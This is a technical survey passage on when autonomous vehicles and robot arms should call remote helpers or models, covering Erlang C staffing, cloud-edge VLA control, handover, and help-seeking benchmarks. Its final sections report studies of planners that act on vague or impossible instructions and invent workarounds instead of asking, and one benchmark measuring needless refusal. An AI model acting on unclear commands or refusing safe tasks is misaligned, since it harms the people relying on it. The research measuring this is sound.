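Chinchali and colleagues made two simplifications that matter for vehicles. They treated delay as a penalty, though they note that a self-driving car may need a hard limit on it. They also assumed that the robot's choices do not affect what it sees next, but a car that waits at a junction will see a different scene from one that drives on.

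The same paper shows how one robot's questions can delay another's. When a single laser scanner sent 33.3 megabits per second over an almost empty Wi-Fi network, only 16.4 arrived, and the researchers attributed the loss to the robot software. When several scanners sent data together, delays and outages began before the researchers could take careful measurements. The cost C therefore depends on how many other machines are asking for help, including when the helpers are people.

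### How long a request waits for a free helper

*Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2020) estimates the wait with the Erlang C formula from queueing theory, which many call centres use to set staffing. For example, a fleet might have 10 helpers who spend an average of 20 seconds on each request, with 24 requests arriving per minute.

1. Each request occupies a helper for a third of a minute, so the load a, the average number of helpers busy, is 24 × ⅓ = 8.
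2. The probability P that a new request finds all m helpers busy is X / (S + X). Here S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(m−1)/(m−1)! is the weight of all situations in which somebody is free, and X = (a^m/m!) × m/(m − a) is the weight of those in which nobody is. With m = 10 and a = 8, S is about 2,136 and X about 1,479, so P is 41%.
3. The mean wait is P × 20/(m − a) seconds, or 0.41 × 20/2 ≈ 4 seconds.

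At 28.5 requests per minute, the load is 9.5, P rises to 83% and the mean wait rises to 0.83 × 20/0.5 ≈ 33 seconds. A 19% increase in requests makes the wait eight times as long. Requests arrive unevenly, and only spare capacity can clear the backlog after a busy spell. The increase cuts that capacity from two helpers to half a helper.

| Helpers | Busy on average | Requests that have to wait | Mean wait |
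| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 8 | 41% | 4 s |
| 10 | 9 | 67% | 13 s |
| 10 | 9.5 | 83% | 33 s |
| 100 | 95 | 51% | 2 s |

These averages include requests that a helper answers at once. Requests that have to wait do so for an average of 10 seconds at a load of 8 and 40 seconds at a load of 9.5. Network latency adds to these times.

A queue can change whether it is worth asking for help. Suppose the cost of 10 in the first example is a fixed 4 plus 0.3 for each of the helper's 20 seconds. A 4-second wait in the queue raises the cost to about 11, still below the benefit of 15. A 33-second wait raises it to about 20, so the same question is no longer worth asking.

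Each request also delays those behind it, so the vehicle's own wait is only part of the cost. According to the formula, one extra request at a load of 8 adds about 34 seconds to the total wait of other vehicles, and at a load of 9.5 it adds about 750 seconds. At 0.3 per second, even the 34 seconds would cost about 10, enough to make asking the worse choice in the example. A vehicle can't measure this cost, so the fleet's operator would have to include it in the threshold for asking, and raise that threshold as the centre gets busier.

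### How many vehicles one helper can serve

A large centre can keep its helpers busier without long waits. In the last row of the table, 95% of the 100 helpers are busy on average and the mean wait is still 2 seconds, because independent requests even out in a large pool.

Goodall applies the formula to every vehicle in the United States, of which about 25.3 million are on the road at the busiest hour. If each needs five minutes of help once every 397 hours, 19,072 operators working in shifts would be enough. Reducing the allowed share of unanswered requests from one in a hundred to one in a billion raises staffing by only 6.3%.

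Goodall's total is very sensitive to how often vehicles ask for help. At one request an hour, it rises to about 7.2 million operators, or 3.5 vehicles per operator employed, compared with about 1,300 in the first case. The 397-hour figure comes from Waymo's 2018 disengagement reports, which count the times a test vehicle's automation was switched off. Some of those were the test driver's choice, and Goodall used the figure for lack of a better one. A vehicle that stops and asks whenever it is unsure may ask far more often.

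The ratio of helpers to vehicles also depends on what the helpers do. Remote driving occupies one person for the whole drive. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found almost no queueing with 0.6 operators per truck. With 0.5, average waits stayed below 20 minutes, which a freight company might accept but which would be too long for a car blocking a lane. The fleet can have fewer operators than trucks mainly because trucks spend time parked between trips.

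*Human in the Loop Automation* (Benjaafar, Wang and Yang, 2025) models a ride-hailing service with fewer remote drivers than cars. It classifies services as supply-limited, intermediate or supply-rich, depending on how many vehicles they have relative to the work. This suggests that no single ratio of remote drivers to cars suits every service.

When a person supervises vehicles continuously, their attention limits how many they can handle. Highways News' *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* describes a Coventry University study that recommends five vehicles per supervisor. With only three, some supervisors intervened too often. The figure of 1,300 vehicles per operator is compatible with this recommendation because it describes a different job.

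### When many vehicles ask at once

Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently and at a steady average rate, which is reasonable for callers with unrelated problems. But the cars in a robotaxi fleet run the same software on the same streets, so a flood or a power cut like the one in San Francisco can make hundreds of them request help within minutes.

Goodall's 2020 paper includes an emergency scenario in which a million extra vehicles take to the road at the busiest hour after a terrorist attack. On the night shift, 57% of requests for help have to wait. Goodall gives an average wait of 8 seconds for those in the queue, but the formula averages over all requests, so queued requests would wait about 14 seconds on average. The scenario is a mild test because it adds traffic but assumes each vehicle still asks for help at the usual rate.

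Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, considers a harder case, where a government lockdown stops the automation and every car in Boston needs a remote driver. That would produce 147,000 requests for 19,072 operators nationwide, not all of them on shift. If the government imposed the lockdown by jamming wireless signals, no operator could reach the cars.

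In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) consider requests for help that arrive in batches rather than one at a time. In their main example, a vehicle detects trouble ahead and sends a description of its situation to the centre, which simulates many possible outcomes. A different person advises on each outcome, so one vehicle creates hundreds of tasks at once.

They find that the number of helpers needed grows more slowly than the number of batches but exactly in proportion to batch size. Drivers in Los Angeles cover about 2.1 times as many miles as drivers in Minneapolis, but Los Angeles would need only 1.8 times as many helpers. Doubling the batch size doubles the number of helpers needed in both cities. The same should hold for a batch of stranded cars, since 200 cars that stop together need 200 free helpers to avoid any wait.

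A centre can quickly fall behind when vehicles start asking for help more often. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) mentions a team of 70 remote operators on duty at any time. The other figures here are assumptions: each request takes 20 seconds, and the fleet has 1,000 vehicles in the affected area. The 70 operators can clear 70 × 180 = 12,600 requests an hour. If each vehicle normally asks every ten minutes, 6,000 requests an hour keep about 33 operators busy, and hardly any vehicle waits. If an event makes each vehicle ask every two minutes, 30,000 requests an hour arrive. That is enough work for about 167 operators, and Erlang C no longer applies, because the formula works only when the load is smaller than the staff.

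If the vehicles repeat their requests every two minutes whether or not anyone has answered, the backlog grows by 290 requests a minute. If each vehicle instead stops until it gets an answer, then drives for two minutes before asking again, the queue settles at about 510 vehicles. Each vehicle then waits nearly two and a half minutes per request, and about 58% of the fleet is stopped at any moment.

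### What helps in a surge

Hiring enough helpers to cover the peak is wasteful. In the example, the peak requires at least 167 helpers, and about 80% of them would have nothing to do in a normal hour. A fleet could share reserve staff with one in another city, provided the same event doesn't affect both.

Handling each request faster has the same effect as adding helpers. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) notes that a command such as "wait" or "bypass from left" takes much less time than steering the car remotely. But for 70 helpers to keep up with 30,000 requests an hour, the average time per request would have to fall below 8.4 seconds, which leaves little time to look at the scene.

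A priority queue changes who waits but adds no capacity. *FleetAgent* (2026) uses compact messages from vehicles to identify which vehicles are likely to need an operator's attention. Suppose a tenth of the 30,000 requests are urgent, for example because the car is blocking an ambulance. With 70 helpers at work, one becomes free about every 0.3 seconds, so an urgent request at the head of the queue waits less than half a second on average. Non-urgent requests wait longer than before. The requests also have to be ranked correctly, and a car that has not detected the ambulance may not report its request as urgent.

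One answer can also serve many vehicles. If the traffic lights at a junction are dead, a helper could decide once how cars should cross and send that instruction to all of them. In the example, the centre catches up if each answer resolves more than 2.4 requests on average, and a power cut could easily produce more duplicates than that. Sharing answers looks like the strongest remedy when every vehicle has the same problem. The danger is that a wrong answer also reaches every vehicle. The expected number of errors need not rise, but the errors would all happen at the same place and time, so each car should still check the instruction against its own sensors.

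Expiry removes requests that no longer matter. If vehicles keep resending requests, ten minutes of the surge leave 2,900 requests waiting from 1,000 vehicles, so at least 1,900 are repeats. A helper who works through them in order will spend most of the time on scenes that have changed. The centre should keep only the latest request from each vehicle, without changing that vehicle's place in the queue. Otherwise, the cars that have been stuck longest could lose their turn each time they send a new one.

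A better fallback makes the wait less harmful. In the surge, a vehicle spends about 146 seconds in the queue and 20 with a helper. At 0.3 per second plus the fee of 4, asking costs about 54, more than three times the benefit of 15. If the car can wait in a parking bay, where a second costs perhaps 0.03, asking costs about 9 and is worthwhile again. But the kerb may not have room for 500 cars, so the operator would also need to stop sending out new trips before the spaces run out.

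## Experiments that divide robot control between the robot and a remote model

A robotaxi needs help only occasionally, but a robot arm that gets its movements from a remote vision-language-action (VLA) model needs a new answer every second or so. The main reason for running the model remotely is its size. *VLA-ULAP* (Cao, Oi and colleagues, 2026) cites timings for π0.5, a widely used VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. The model takes 76.4 ms to respond on a desktop graphics card that can draw 450 watts, and 457.9 ms on a robot computer that can draw 130 watts. At 30 movements per second, an arm would make about 14 movements before the slower answer arrived.

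Contact with objects is the main reason to keep some control on the robot, because output the remote model computed before a cup slipped cannot correct for the slip.

Better software weakens the case for remote computing. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists only 72.8 ms for π0.5 on a robot computer from the same family. The model is also only one source of delay. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) measured 61.6 ms for a model's computation, about 50 ms for the camera image to reach the computer, and 15 ms for the arm to respond to a command. About half of that delay would remain even if the model took no time.

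### What crosses the network

Most of what a robot sends to a remote vision-language-action (VLA) model is images. *VLA Handover* (Nishio, 2026) describes a request with two colour images, about 0.78 megabytes before compression, and a reply with 50 movements of seven numbers each. Designs differ more in the reply than in the request, and the reply determines how much the robot must compute itself.

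| What comes back | What the robot adds | When the reply goes out of date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One movement | Nothing | Almost at once |
| An action chunk | It executes the movements in order | During the chunk, if anything unexpected happens |
| Learned task features | A current image and a small network that computes movements | When the task reaches a new stage |
| A subtask in words | A complete VLA | When the subtask ends or stops making sense |

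Sending one movement at a time works badly over a network. *Speculative Policy Orchestration* (2026) considers arms that need a command every 10 to 20 ms and networks with delays of 30 to 100 ms, so a command can arrive ten steps late. Sending several movements together, as an action chunk, keeps the arm supplied with commands, but the arm doesn't react to new images while it executes the chunk. Cao and colleagues measured the effect of chunk length with SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Executing 50 movements per call instead of 20 cut the number of calls by 53.4%, but the success rate fell from 64.88% to 50.25%.

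Learned task features are lists of numbers that encode what the large model has extracted from the image and the instruction. The robot needs a network trained to use those particular numbers, so engineers usually have to train the large model and the robot's network together. Sending instructions in words avoids that dependence. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a planning model sends a VLA instructions such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage", and the VLA works out the movements. Such an instruction stays valid for several seconds or more, but if only the planner is remote, the robot has to run a complete VLA on board.

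### Moving while the next chunk is on its way

A robot arm that stops to wait for every reply from the remote model can lose a lot of time. *Scaling VLA Serving Under Robotic Execution Constraints* (2026) delayed the replies to a real parcel-handling robot. Raising the added delay from 100 to 200 ms lengthened the time per parcel by about 0.7 seconds, the increase expected if the robot waited for seven replies per parcel.

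Asynchronous execution avoids the stops by requesting a new chunk before the old one runs out. In an example from *JEPA-Tuner* (2026), the model outputs 12 movements and the robot executes eight. The camera captures an image at step 5, and the model takes four steps to respond. When the new chunk arrives, its movements for steps 5 to 8 are out of date, so the robot skips them and executes those for steps 9 to 16. The last movement it executes comes 11 steps after the image, compared with seven if the chunk had arrived instantly.

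The new chunk may also not match the old one, which makes the arm jerk where they join. Real-time chunking (RTC) reduces this problem. *FluxVLA Engine* (2026) explains that RTC fixes the movements the robot will certainly make before the new chunk arrives, then generates the rest to continue from them. This requires extra computation at every call. A later version, training-time RTC, avoids this computation by simulating delays during training, so that the model learns to continue a chunk. *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and keeps successive chunks consistent with a calculation that needs less compute.

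Even when a new chunk of movements joins the previous one smoothly, it is still based on an old image. VLASH, a 2025 method, predicts where the arm will be when the new chunk starts and gives the model that position instead of the current one. The arm's position is fairly easy to predict because the system knows which movements are coming, but a person may move an object, such as a cup, in the meantime. *FutureRTC* (2026) tries to predict the camera observation as well.

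Other new variants change when the computation happens. *RAVEL* (2026) keeps refining movements that the robot has not yet executed. *React When You Need To* (2026) requests a new chunk when the surroundings change instead of at a fixed rate, which should reduce the number of calls when little changes.

Wen and colleagues tested when these delays matter, using simulated objects that moved at controlled speeds. Their arm made 20 movements per second. At an object speed of 0.1 m/s, a 100 ms delay cut the success rate for setting a bowl on a moving plate from 71.5% to 40.5%. The rate for grasping a bowl from a moving cabinet fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%. When the objects were almost still, even a 200 ms delay changed success rates by only a few percentage points. Objects stay still in most LIBERO tests, so those tests are a poor measure of how well a robot copes with delay in a changing scene.

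Part of the loss comes from acting on old images and part from stopping. Suppose the robot executes H movements per chunk and a reply takes L steps. If the robot waits for each reply, the average age of the image behind a movement is

(H − 1)/2 + L

steps. An asynchronous robot that requests its next chunk as late as possible has the same average, so any improvement must come from not stopping. When the task was to drop an object into a moving basket with a delay of 200 ms, this change alone raised π0.5's success from 48.5% to 81.5%. A different VLA, GR00T N1.7, improved only from 30.0% to 32.0%.

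If the robot instead requests a new chunk as soon as the last one arrives, the average age becomes (3L − 1)/2 steps. With H = 5 and a delay of 100 ms, this lowers the average age from 200 to 125 ms. With a delay of 250 ms, both formulas give 350 ms. Constant requests also keep the server busier.

Wen and colleagues then compared places where π0.5 could run, testing the best execution method for each on a plate moving at 0.075 m/s.

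| Where the model runs | Delay | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot computer | 73 ms | 84.5% |
| Nearby graphics card, over Wi-Fi | 38 ms | 95.0% |
| Shared server over 5G, at most 5 requests per second | 43 ms | 82.0% |
| Remote server, over a slow connection | 218 ms | 41.5% |

The trials are simulated and the network delays are assumed, but the ranking is informative. The robot succeeded more often with a nearby server than with its own computer when it could use the server freely. Limiting its requests removed that advantage, and the slow connection cut the success rate to half that of the robot's own computer.

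### Old features, current images

CloudEdgeVLA, the system in *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization*, is designed for remote output that arrives late, and it corrects for the delay on the robot. A seven-billion-parameter model in the cloud turns old camera images into task features. A small network on the robot, called the action head, combines the most recently received features with a current image and outputs the next movements. The action head never waits for the cloud and does not need the age of the features as an input.

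Peng and colleagues, who built the system, trained it on pairs of frames from recorded demonstrations. One frame is current and the other is up to 20 steps old. The cloud model encodes both, and the action head combines each encoding with the current image to predict a movement. Training compares both predictions with the same correct movement:

loss = (1 − λ) × (error using the current frame) + λ × (error using the old frame)

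The weight λ starts at zero and grows early in training. An old frame does not reliably show where the gripper is now, but it still shows which object the task involves and roughly how far the task has progressed. Training therefore encourages the cloud model to encode the task rather than the exact position, which comes from the current image, though Peng and colleagues say this outcome is not mathematically guaranteed.

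CloudEdgeVLA was tested on the four LIBERO suites, with each delay drawn at random between one step and a maximum. The ranges below cover all four suites.

| Maximum delay | CloudEdgeVLA | VLASH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91.7–97.9% | 93.5–99.6% |
| 10 steps | 83.2–94.4% | 45.6–62.8% |
| 20 steps | 78.1–92.1% | 5.0–28.2% |
| 40 steps | 63.8–78.0% | 0.0–6.4% |

Peng and colleagues do not state how long a step lasts. At the 20 steps per second that Wen and colleagues use on LIBERO, a maximum delay of 40 steps would last two seconds, and the average delay would be about one second. That maximum is twice the longest delay used in training.

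In one suite with delays of up to 10 steps, success fell from 94.2% to 80.6% without the current image, and to 84.6% without old frames in training.

The comparison leaves out an arm that stops and waits for each reply. Objects in these suites stay where they are unless the robot moves them, so such an arm would probably keep most of its normal success rate and just take longer. The test shows that CloudEdgeVLA can keep moving on old information far better than VLASH can, but not that it completes more tasks than a robot that waits.

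Waiting is less useful if the target moves. Peng and colleagues tested a moving target with a real robot arm, which had to put a toy bear in a box. In half the trials, the target shifted by up to 10 cm while the arm was reaching. Each percentage comes from ten trials.

| Added round trip | CloudEdgeVLA, static / moving | VLASH, static / moving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 ms | 100% / 90% | 100% / 90% |
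| 400 ms | 90% / 90% | 60% / 30% |
| 1,000 ms | 80% / 70% | 0% / 0% |

Seven successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 40% to 89%, while none in ten suggests a rate below about 28%. The difference between the systems at 1,000 ms is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between 80% and 70% is not meaningful with so few trials. The trial used a workstation with a powerful graphics card in place of the robot's onboard computer, so it did not test whether the action head runs fast enough on cheap hardware.

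The action head does not wait for new features, which is a weakness when the connection fails. It keeps using the last features it received, even if the task has since moved on or a person has taken the bear away. Peng and colleagues say that real deployments still need timestamps on the features and a local fallback policy for long disconnections. Their onboard camera encoder may also miss depth, force and contact, which matter most when the gripper touches something.

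Some disconnections are predictable because coverage varies from place to place. *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity* (2026) has a mobile robot choose where to send a request, taking into account where it will be when the reply arrives. That could reduce the number of gaps but wouldn't help in an unexpected outage.

### Remote calls on a schedule

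Cao and colleagues' VLA-ULAP alternates between two complete controllers. A remote VLA produces some action chunks, and a small predictor on the robot produces the others from current images, the arm's position and its most recent movements. The predictor has about 7.4 million parameters, roughly one four-hundredth as many as GR00T N1.7, the VLA used in the real-robot test. It uses none of the remote model's internal features, so engineers can train it without changing that model.

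On a small robot computer that costs a few hundred dollars, the onboard predictor took 20.7 ms and used 0.122 joules per chunk. GR00T took 289.3 ms and used 40.46 joules per chunk on a workstation graphics card, not counting network delay. The energy figures leave out what each device uses when idle, and GR00T's figure covers only the graphics card.

The robot switches between controllers on a fixed schedule. For the onboard predictor to produce three quarters of the chunks, the robot makes one remote call, then three local predictions, and then repeats the cycle. Cao and colleagues used this setting on a real arm, where each chunk had 16 movements at 30 per second, so the robot called the remote vision-language-action (VLA) model about once for every two seconds of movement.

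The arm put a ping-pong ball in a bowl or a glue stick in a cup, in 75 trials per task for each system. Calls per successful trial fell by about 70%, with no loss of success:

| Task | Successes, GR00T alone | Successes, VLA-ULAP | Remote calls per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ping-pong ball | 63 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 17.3 → 5.1 |
| Glue stick | 72 of 75 | 73 of 75 | 19.0 → 5.3 |

From these counts, Cao and colleagues estimate that VLA-ULAP used about 65% less computing time and 70% less energy per successful trial. They had to estimate the savings because the onboard predictor ran on a Mac during the trials, and they measured the small robot computer separately. In simulations with four other combinations of model and benchmark, the system made 45.3% to 77.3% fewer calls and kept 95.0% to 98.5% of the original success rate.

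Faster local decisions can also raise success rates. Cao and colleagues simulated two tasks with moving obstacles, with a 150 ms delay for π0.5 and no delay for the onboard predictor. Replacing half of the decisions with local predictions raised success from 77.5% to 88.5% on one task and from 50.0% to 65.5% on the other. They had chosen these two tasks from five after testing sensitivity to delay, so the gains are probably larger than they would be on an average task.

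The simulations give some idea of how well the onboard predictor would work if the connection dropped. On LIBERO, the success rate was 78.2% when GR00T produced only the first chunk and the predictor produced the rest, compared with 93.2% when GR00T produced every chunk. The predictor would therefore be useful for continuing a simple task offline, but on longer chains of tasks, success fell more steeply as it took over more of the work. Cao and colleagues warn that the predictor is not a safety controller.

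The VLA-ULAP experiments also tested calling the remote VLA when the onboard predictor was in an unfamiliar situation, measured by the distance between its current internal state and its states in training. On recorded data, this reduced prediction errors by 1% to 2%. Results were inconsistent when the predictor controlled a simulated arm. With one remote model, the method improved success at seven of the eight call rates tested. With another, it improved success at four and reduced it at three. VLA-ULAP kept the fixed schedule, so it divides control by speed and cost and does not escalate difficult cases.

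### Handing over before the small model fails

In Nishio's VLA Handover, SmolVLA runs onboard and controls a simulated arm until an alert predicts failure, and then π0.5 takes over from a server for the rest of the task. The system raises the alert only when the current observation looks unlike those from successful runs and 16 action chunks sampled from SmolVLA for the same image also differ in where they would move the arm. Either sign alone can appear in successful runs.

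Before the handover, the robot opens its gripper and returns to its starting position. This reset raised the success rate by 5 to 15 percentage points, presumably because π0.5 does better from a familiar starting position than from the middle of a failed attempt. The reset would be a poor choice when the arm is holding something it must not drop, such as a full glass.

| LIBERO suite | SmolVLA alone | With handover | π0.5 throughout | Requests avoided |
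| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object | 83.8% | 94.4% | 96.8% | 77% |
| Goal | 76.3% | 91.0% | 94.0% | 60% |
| Spatial | 67.3% | 89.7% | 94.0% | 49% |
| Long | 35.0% | 63.6% | 93.2% | 34% |

On the Object suite, Nishio estimates that one server could support about 12 robots with handover and two without it. The estimate ignores queueing, so it is an upper limit.

SmolVLA handed over 71% of the long tasks to π0.5, which completed only 49% of those it received, compared with 93.2% when it controlled the arm from the start. By the time the alert came, the arm had often made a mistake that π0.5 couldn't undo, or too little time remained. Failed rescues accounted for 63% of all requests. The system estimates whether SmolVLA will fail, but not whether π0.5 can still do better.

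Handing tasks over too readily also caused failures. With a very sensitive alert on the Object suite, SmolVLA handed over 382 tasks that it would have completed alone, and π0.5 failed 75 of them. Overall success fell to 82.8%, slightly below SmolVLA's rate on its own, and the robot made more requests than it would have with π0.5 in control throughout.

Nishio compared the alert with a timer that hands over any task still unfinished at a set time. The alert did better on Goal and Spatial, by 4 and 9 percentage points. The timer did about as well on Long, and came within a percentage point on Object when the time was well chosen. Together with Cao and colleagues' mixed results, this suggests that using a robot's own signs of trouble to decide when to call a remote model works only modestly better than using a timer.

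The results also depend on extra time. Nishio allowed 25 seconds per task on Object instead of the benchmark's usual 14. With the usual limit, nearly all the benefit disappeared: handover achieved 82.4% and SmolVLA alone 82.0%. The simulated scene also stood still while the robot waited for a reply. A handover that takes several seconds is fast enough when an arm has failed to pick up a box, but too slow when it is about to hit somebody.

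### What Google DeepMind and Figure have built

Google DeepMind's split model from March 2025, described in *Gemini Robotics*, ran its cloud part and its onboard decoder continuously and divided control between them by speed. Three months later, Google released a version that runs entirely on the robot, and its *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* claims that this version performed similarly to the split model. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* later compared a newer model with both on real robots and found that the newer one handled unfamiliar scenes, instructions and tasks better. The comparison doesn't show how much running locally reduces performance, because the onboard model was also older and trained on less data.

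Google DeepMind announced three robotics models in July 2026 (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). The announcement describes Gemini Robotics 2 as the company's most advanced vision-language-action model (VLA) but does not say where it runs. A separate reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans tasks that last several minutes and coordinates with the VLA. The third model, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, is an onboard VLA based on the company's Gemma models for local devices. Parada reports that it can adapt to a new two-armed robot with typically fewer than 200 examples. The announcement gives no response times or success rates for the onboard model, and presents it as an alternative to the larger VLA, not as a fallback for when the connection drops.

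Figure's Helix also divides control among layers that run at different speeds, but keeps them all on the robot. All the layers run continuously, including the slow one that interprets language, so the faster layers do not escalate to it when they have trouble. Running onboard avoids network delay, but the slow layer's output can still be out of date when a faster layer uses it.

Of these products, Gemini Robotics ER 2 comes closest to escalation. Parada says it can stop the robot when someone comes too close. Parada also introduces a benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests, among other things, whether a reasoning model requests human help when it is uncertain.

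## Tests of whether robots stop or ask at the right time

Before a robot can ask for help, it has to detect that it may be about to make a mistake. A neural network's output alone doesn't reveal this, because a bad movement command looks much like a good one. Engineers therefore rely on indirect signals, each of which misses some kinds of error.

### Signals that a robot may be wrong

Some vision-language-action models (VLAs) generate movements partly at random, so the robot can run the model several times on one image and compare the results. If the movements would send the arm to very different places, the model probably has no clear solution. Nishio's handover system measured this spread across 16 samples. The signal can fail when the model has learned something false, because all 16 samples may then contain the same mistake.

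A planner built on a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) it might produce next. A low probability for the chosen plan suggests uncertainty, but a long sentence tends to get a lower probability than a short one with the same meaning.

A robot can also measure how unfamiliar its situation is by comparing the current image, or the network's internal state, with those from training. But unfamiliarity is not the same as difficulty. A new tablecloth may greatly change the image without changing the task, and someone in a familiar kitchen may ask for something impossible.

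Another approach is to add a second model that monitors the first. According to the review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), most VLA systems could not detect their own failures. One exception was SAFE, a detector that looks for signs of failure in the VLA's internal representations. The later survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) compares many such monitors. Several of them judge an action only after it has ended, so a robot can pick up a block it has dropped but can't avoid breaking a glass.

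Fixed triggers are the simplest signals. The same survey lists a grasping system that tries again only if its gripper is empty, and otherwise stops or asks. *Recova* (2026) asks for a person's help when no recovery attempt succeeds, then uses the person's demonstration to improve later recoveries. Engineers can read and check such rules, but the rules catch only the problems that someone foresaw when writing them.

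### How KnowNo decides when to ask

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, which uses a language model's token probabilities to decide when a robot should ask for help. Suppose someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". Each option is given a letter, and the model is asked to choose one. The probability it assigns to each letter serves as its confidence in that option. Because every answer is a single letter, the length of an option's wording doesn't affect this measure.

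The robot still needs a threshold for how much confidence makes an option worth considering. KnowNo sets it by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses solved examples:

1. People label the correct step in each of N example situations.
2. Each example gets a score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct step.
3. For an error target ε, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
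4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose own score is no higher than the threshold. If exactly one survives, the robot acts on it, and otherwise it asks.

With 100 examples and a 10% error target, 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, so the threshold is the 91st smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.8. The robot then keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, the robot keeps both and asks which one to use. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.85, no other option can reach 0.2, and the robot goes ahead without asking.

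The proof ranks the new situation's score among the examples' scores. If the new situation comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 positions. The chance that it falls in the first 91 is 91/101, or 90.1%, so the correct step is kept at least 90% of the time. If the person always answers correctly, at least 90% of the plans are correct too.

This argument holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. A poor model leaves more options above the threshold, so the robot asks more often. When Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5 on the kitchen tasks without running the robot, the rate of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the help rate was 86%, compared with 67% for a better model.

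The 90.1% is also an average over all the sets of examples that engineers might have collected. A single set of 100 could easily give 87% or 93%. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a stricter threshold, so the target holds for 99% of possible sets. For plans with several steps, they scored each example by the lowest confidence score among its correct steps, which extends the guarantee to the whole plan.

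They ran 200 simulated trials for each of three kinds of ambiguity, with a target of 85% success. KnowNo stayed closer to the target than the alternatives. It asked in 18% of cases when the instruction used an odd word for an object and in 79% when it left a number vague. They also tested real robots:

| Test | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
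| Sorting toy food, 50 trials | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% of trials, 58% of steps |
| Sorting toy food, never asking | None | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Office kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Office kitchen, never asking | None | 62% | 51% | Never |

With a simpler rule, which keeps adding options until their combined confidence reaches a set total, the robot needed help in 72% of the sorting steps and 81% of the kitchen tasks to get the same rate of correct plans. KnowNo's help rate was about 14 percentage points lower in each test. A robot that asks for help in 92% of trials is not very autonomous, but these tasks included a lot of deliberate ambiguity. The help rate would probably be much lower in a home where most requests are clear.

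The guarantee no longer holds when the new setting differs from the examples, because the new score is no longer equally likely to fall in any position among the example scores. If the model is confidently wrong in unfamiliar places, the robot will rarely ask for help there, although that is where it most needs it. Suppose the robot moves from the kitchen to a workshop, where the model gives a wrong step a confidence of 0.90 and the correct one 0.05. Only the wrong step passes the cutoff, so the robot acts without asking.

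Even in a familiar kitchen, KnowNo guarantees only an average accuracy across requests. If 5% of requests involved metal bowls and microwaves, the robot could get every one of them wrong and still meet a 90% target. KnowNo also doesn't weigh the harm a mistake could do against the burden of asking, so a question about which cola to fetch counts the same as one that prevents a fire. The guarantee covers the choice of plan but not whether the robot can carry it out. The robot chose a correct plan in 87% of the kitchen tasks but completed only 76% of the tasks.

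### Planners that act when they should ask

Later vision-language models can plan directly from camera images, but many of them rarely ask questions unless told they can. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave six such models 6,069 instructions about 1,250 images from robotics datasets. The correct response was always to ask a question, or to withhold action and explain why. Some instructions named an object missing from the image. Others were vague ("Move that over there") or contradictory ("Give me the red wooden block without touching it").

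The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained in 39.0% of cases. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which Google built for planning robot tasks, abstained in 16.5%. Across the six models, the rate was 41.3% when the object was missing but 2.6% when several objects fitted the description. More reasoning effort made models in the GPT 5.4 family abstain less often. Yeke and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning helps a model devise a workaround when it should have questioned the instruction.

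Changing the prompt had a far larger effect. Yeke and colleagues told two models that abstaining was acceptable and reran 1,000 tasks. The abstention rate rose from 18.2% to 90.8% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT 5.4 Mini. The low default rates therefore seem to result more from the prompt's wording than from limits in what the models could recognise.

However, the benchmark contains no instruction that a robot should simply carry out, so a model that declined everything would score 100%. The benchmark therefore can't show whether the new prompt also made the models question ordinary requests.

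Some of its "errors" would also be sensible in a real kitchen. If several blocks lie on the table and someone asks for "the wooden block", picking one at random does little harm, and asking may be more of a nuisance. Ren and colleagues, by contrast, counted either Coke or Pepsi as correct when someone asked for "a cola" in their kitchen test. In 287 cases, GPT 5.4 proposed searching for the object before acting on it. A real robot could look in the cupboard, but a test with still images has to count that as a failure to abstain.

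### Too little caution and too much

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks that are safe to carry out, so that needless caution can be detected. The model must choose one of six responses: proceed, refuse, ask for clarification, proceed under stated constraints, recover from a failure on its own, or escalate to a person. The benchmark has 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of two to eight images. Only the sequence tasks include recovery and escalation. An answer counts as complete if the model selects the right response, identifies the risk and proposes a workable next action.

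Claude Opus 5.5 gave the most complete answers, with 56.1% on single images and 61.5% on sequences, compared with 55.8% and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra. In sequences that called for a question, Opus 5.5 chose clarification 88.9% of the time and Astra 92.2%. These models are newer than those Yeke and colleagues tested, but the explicit list of responses probably also helped, as the new prompt had.

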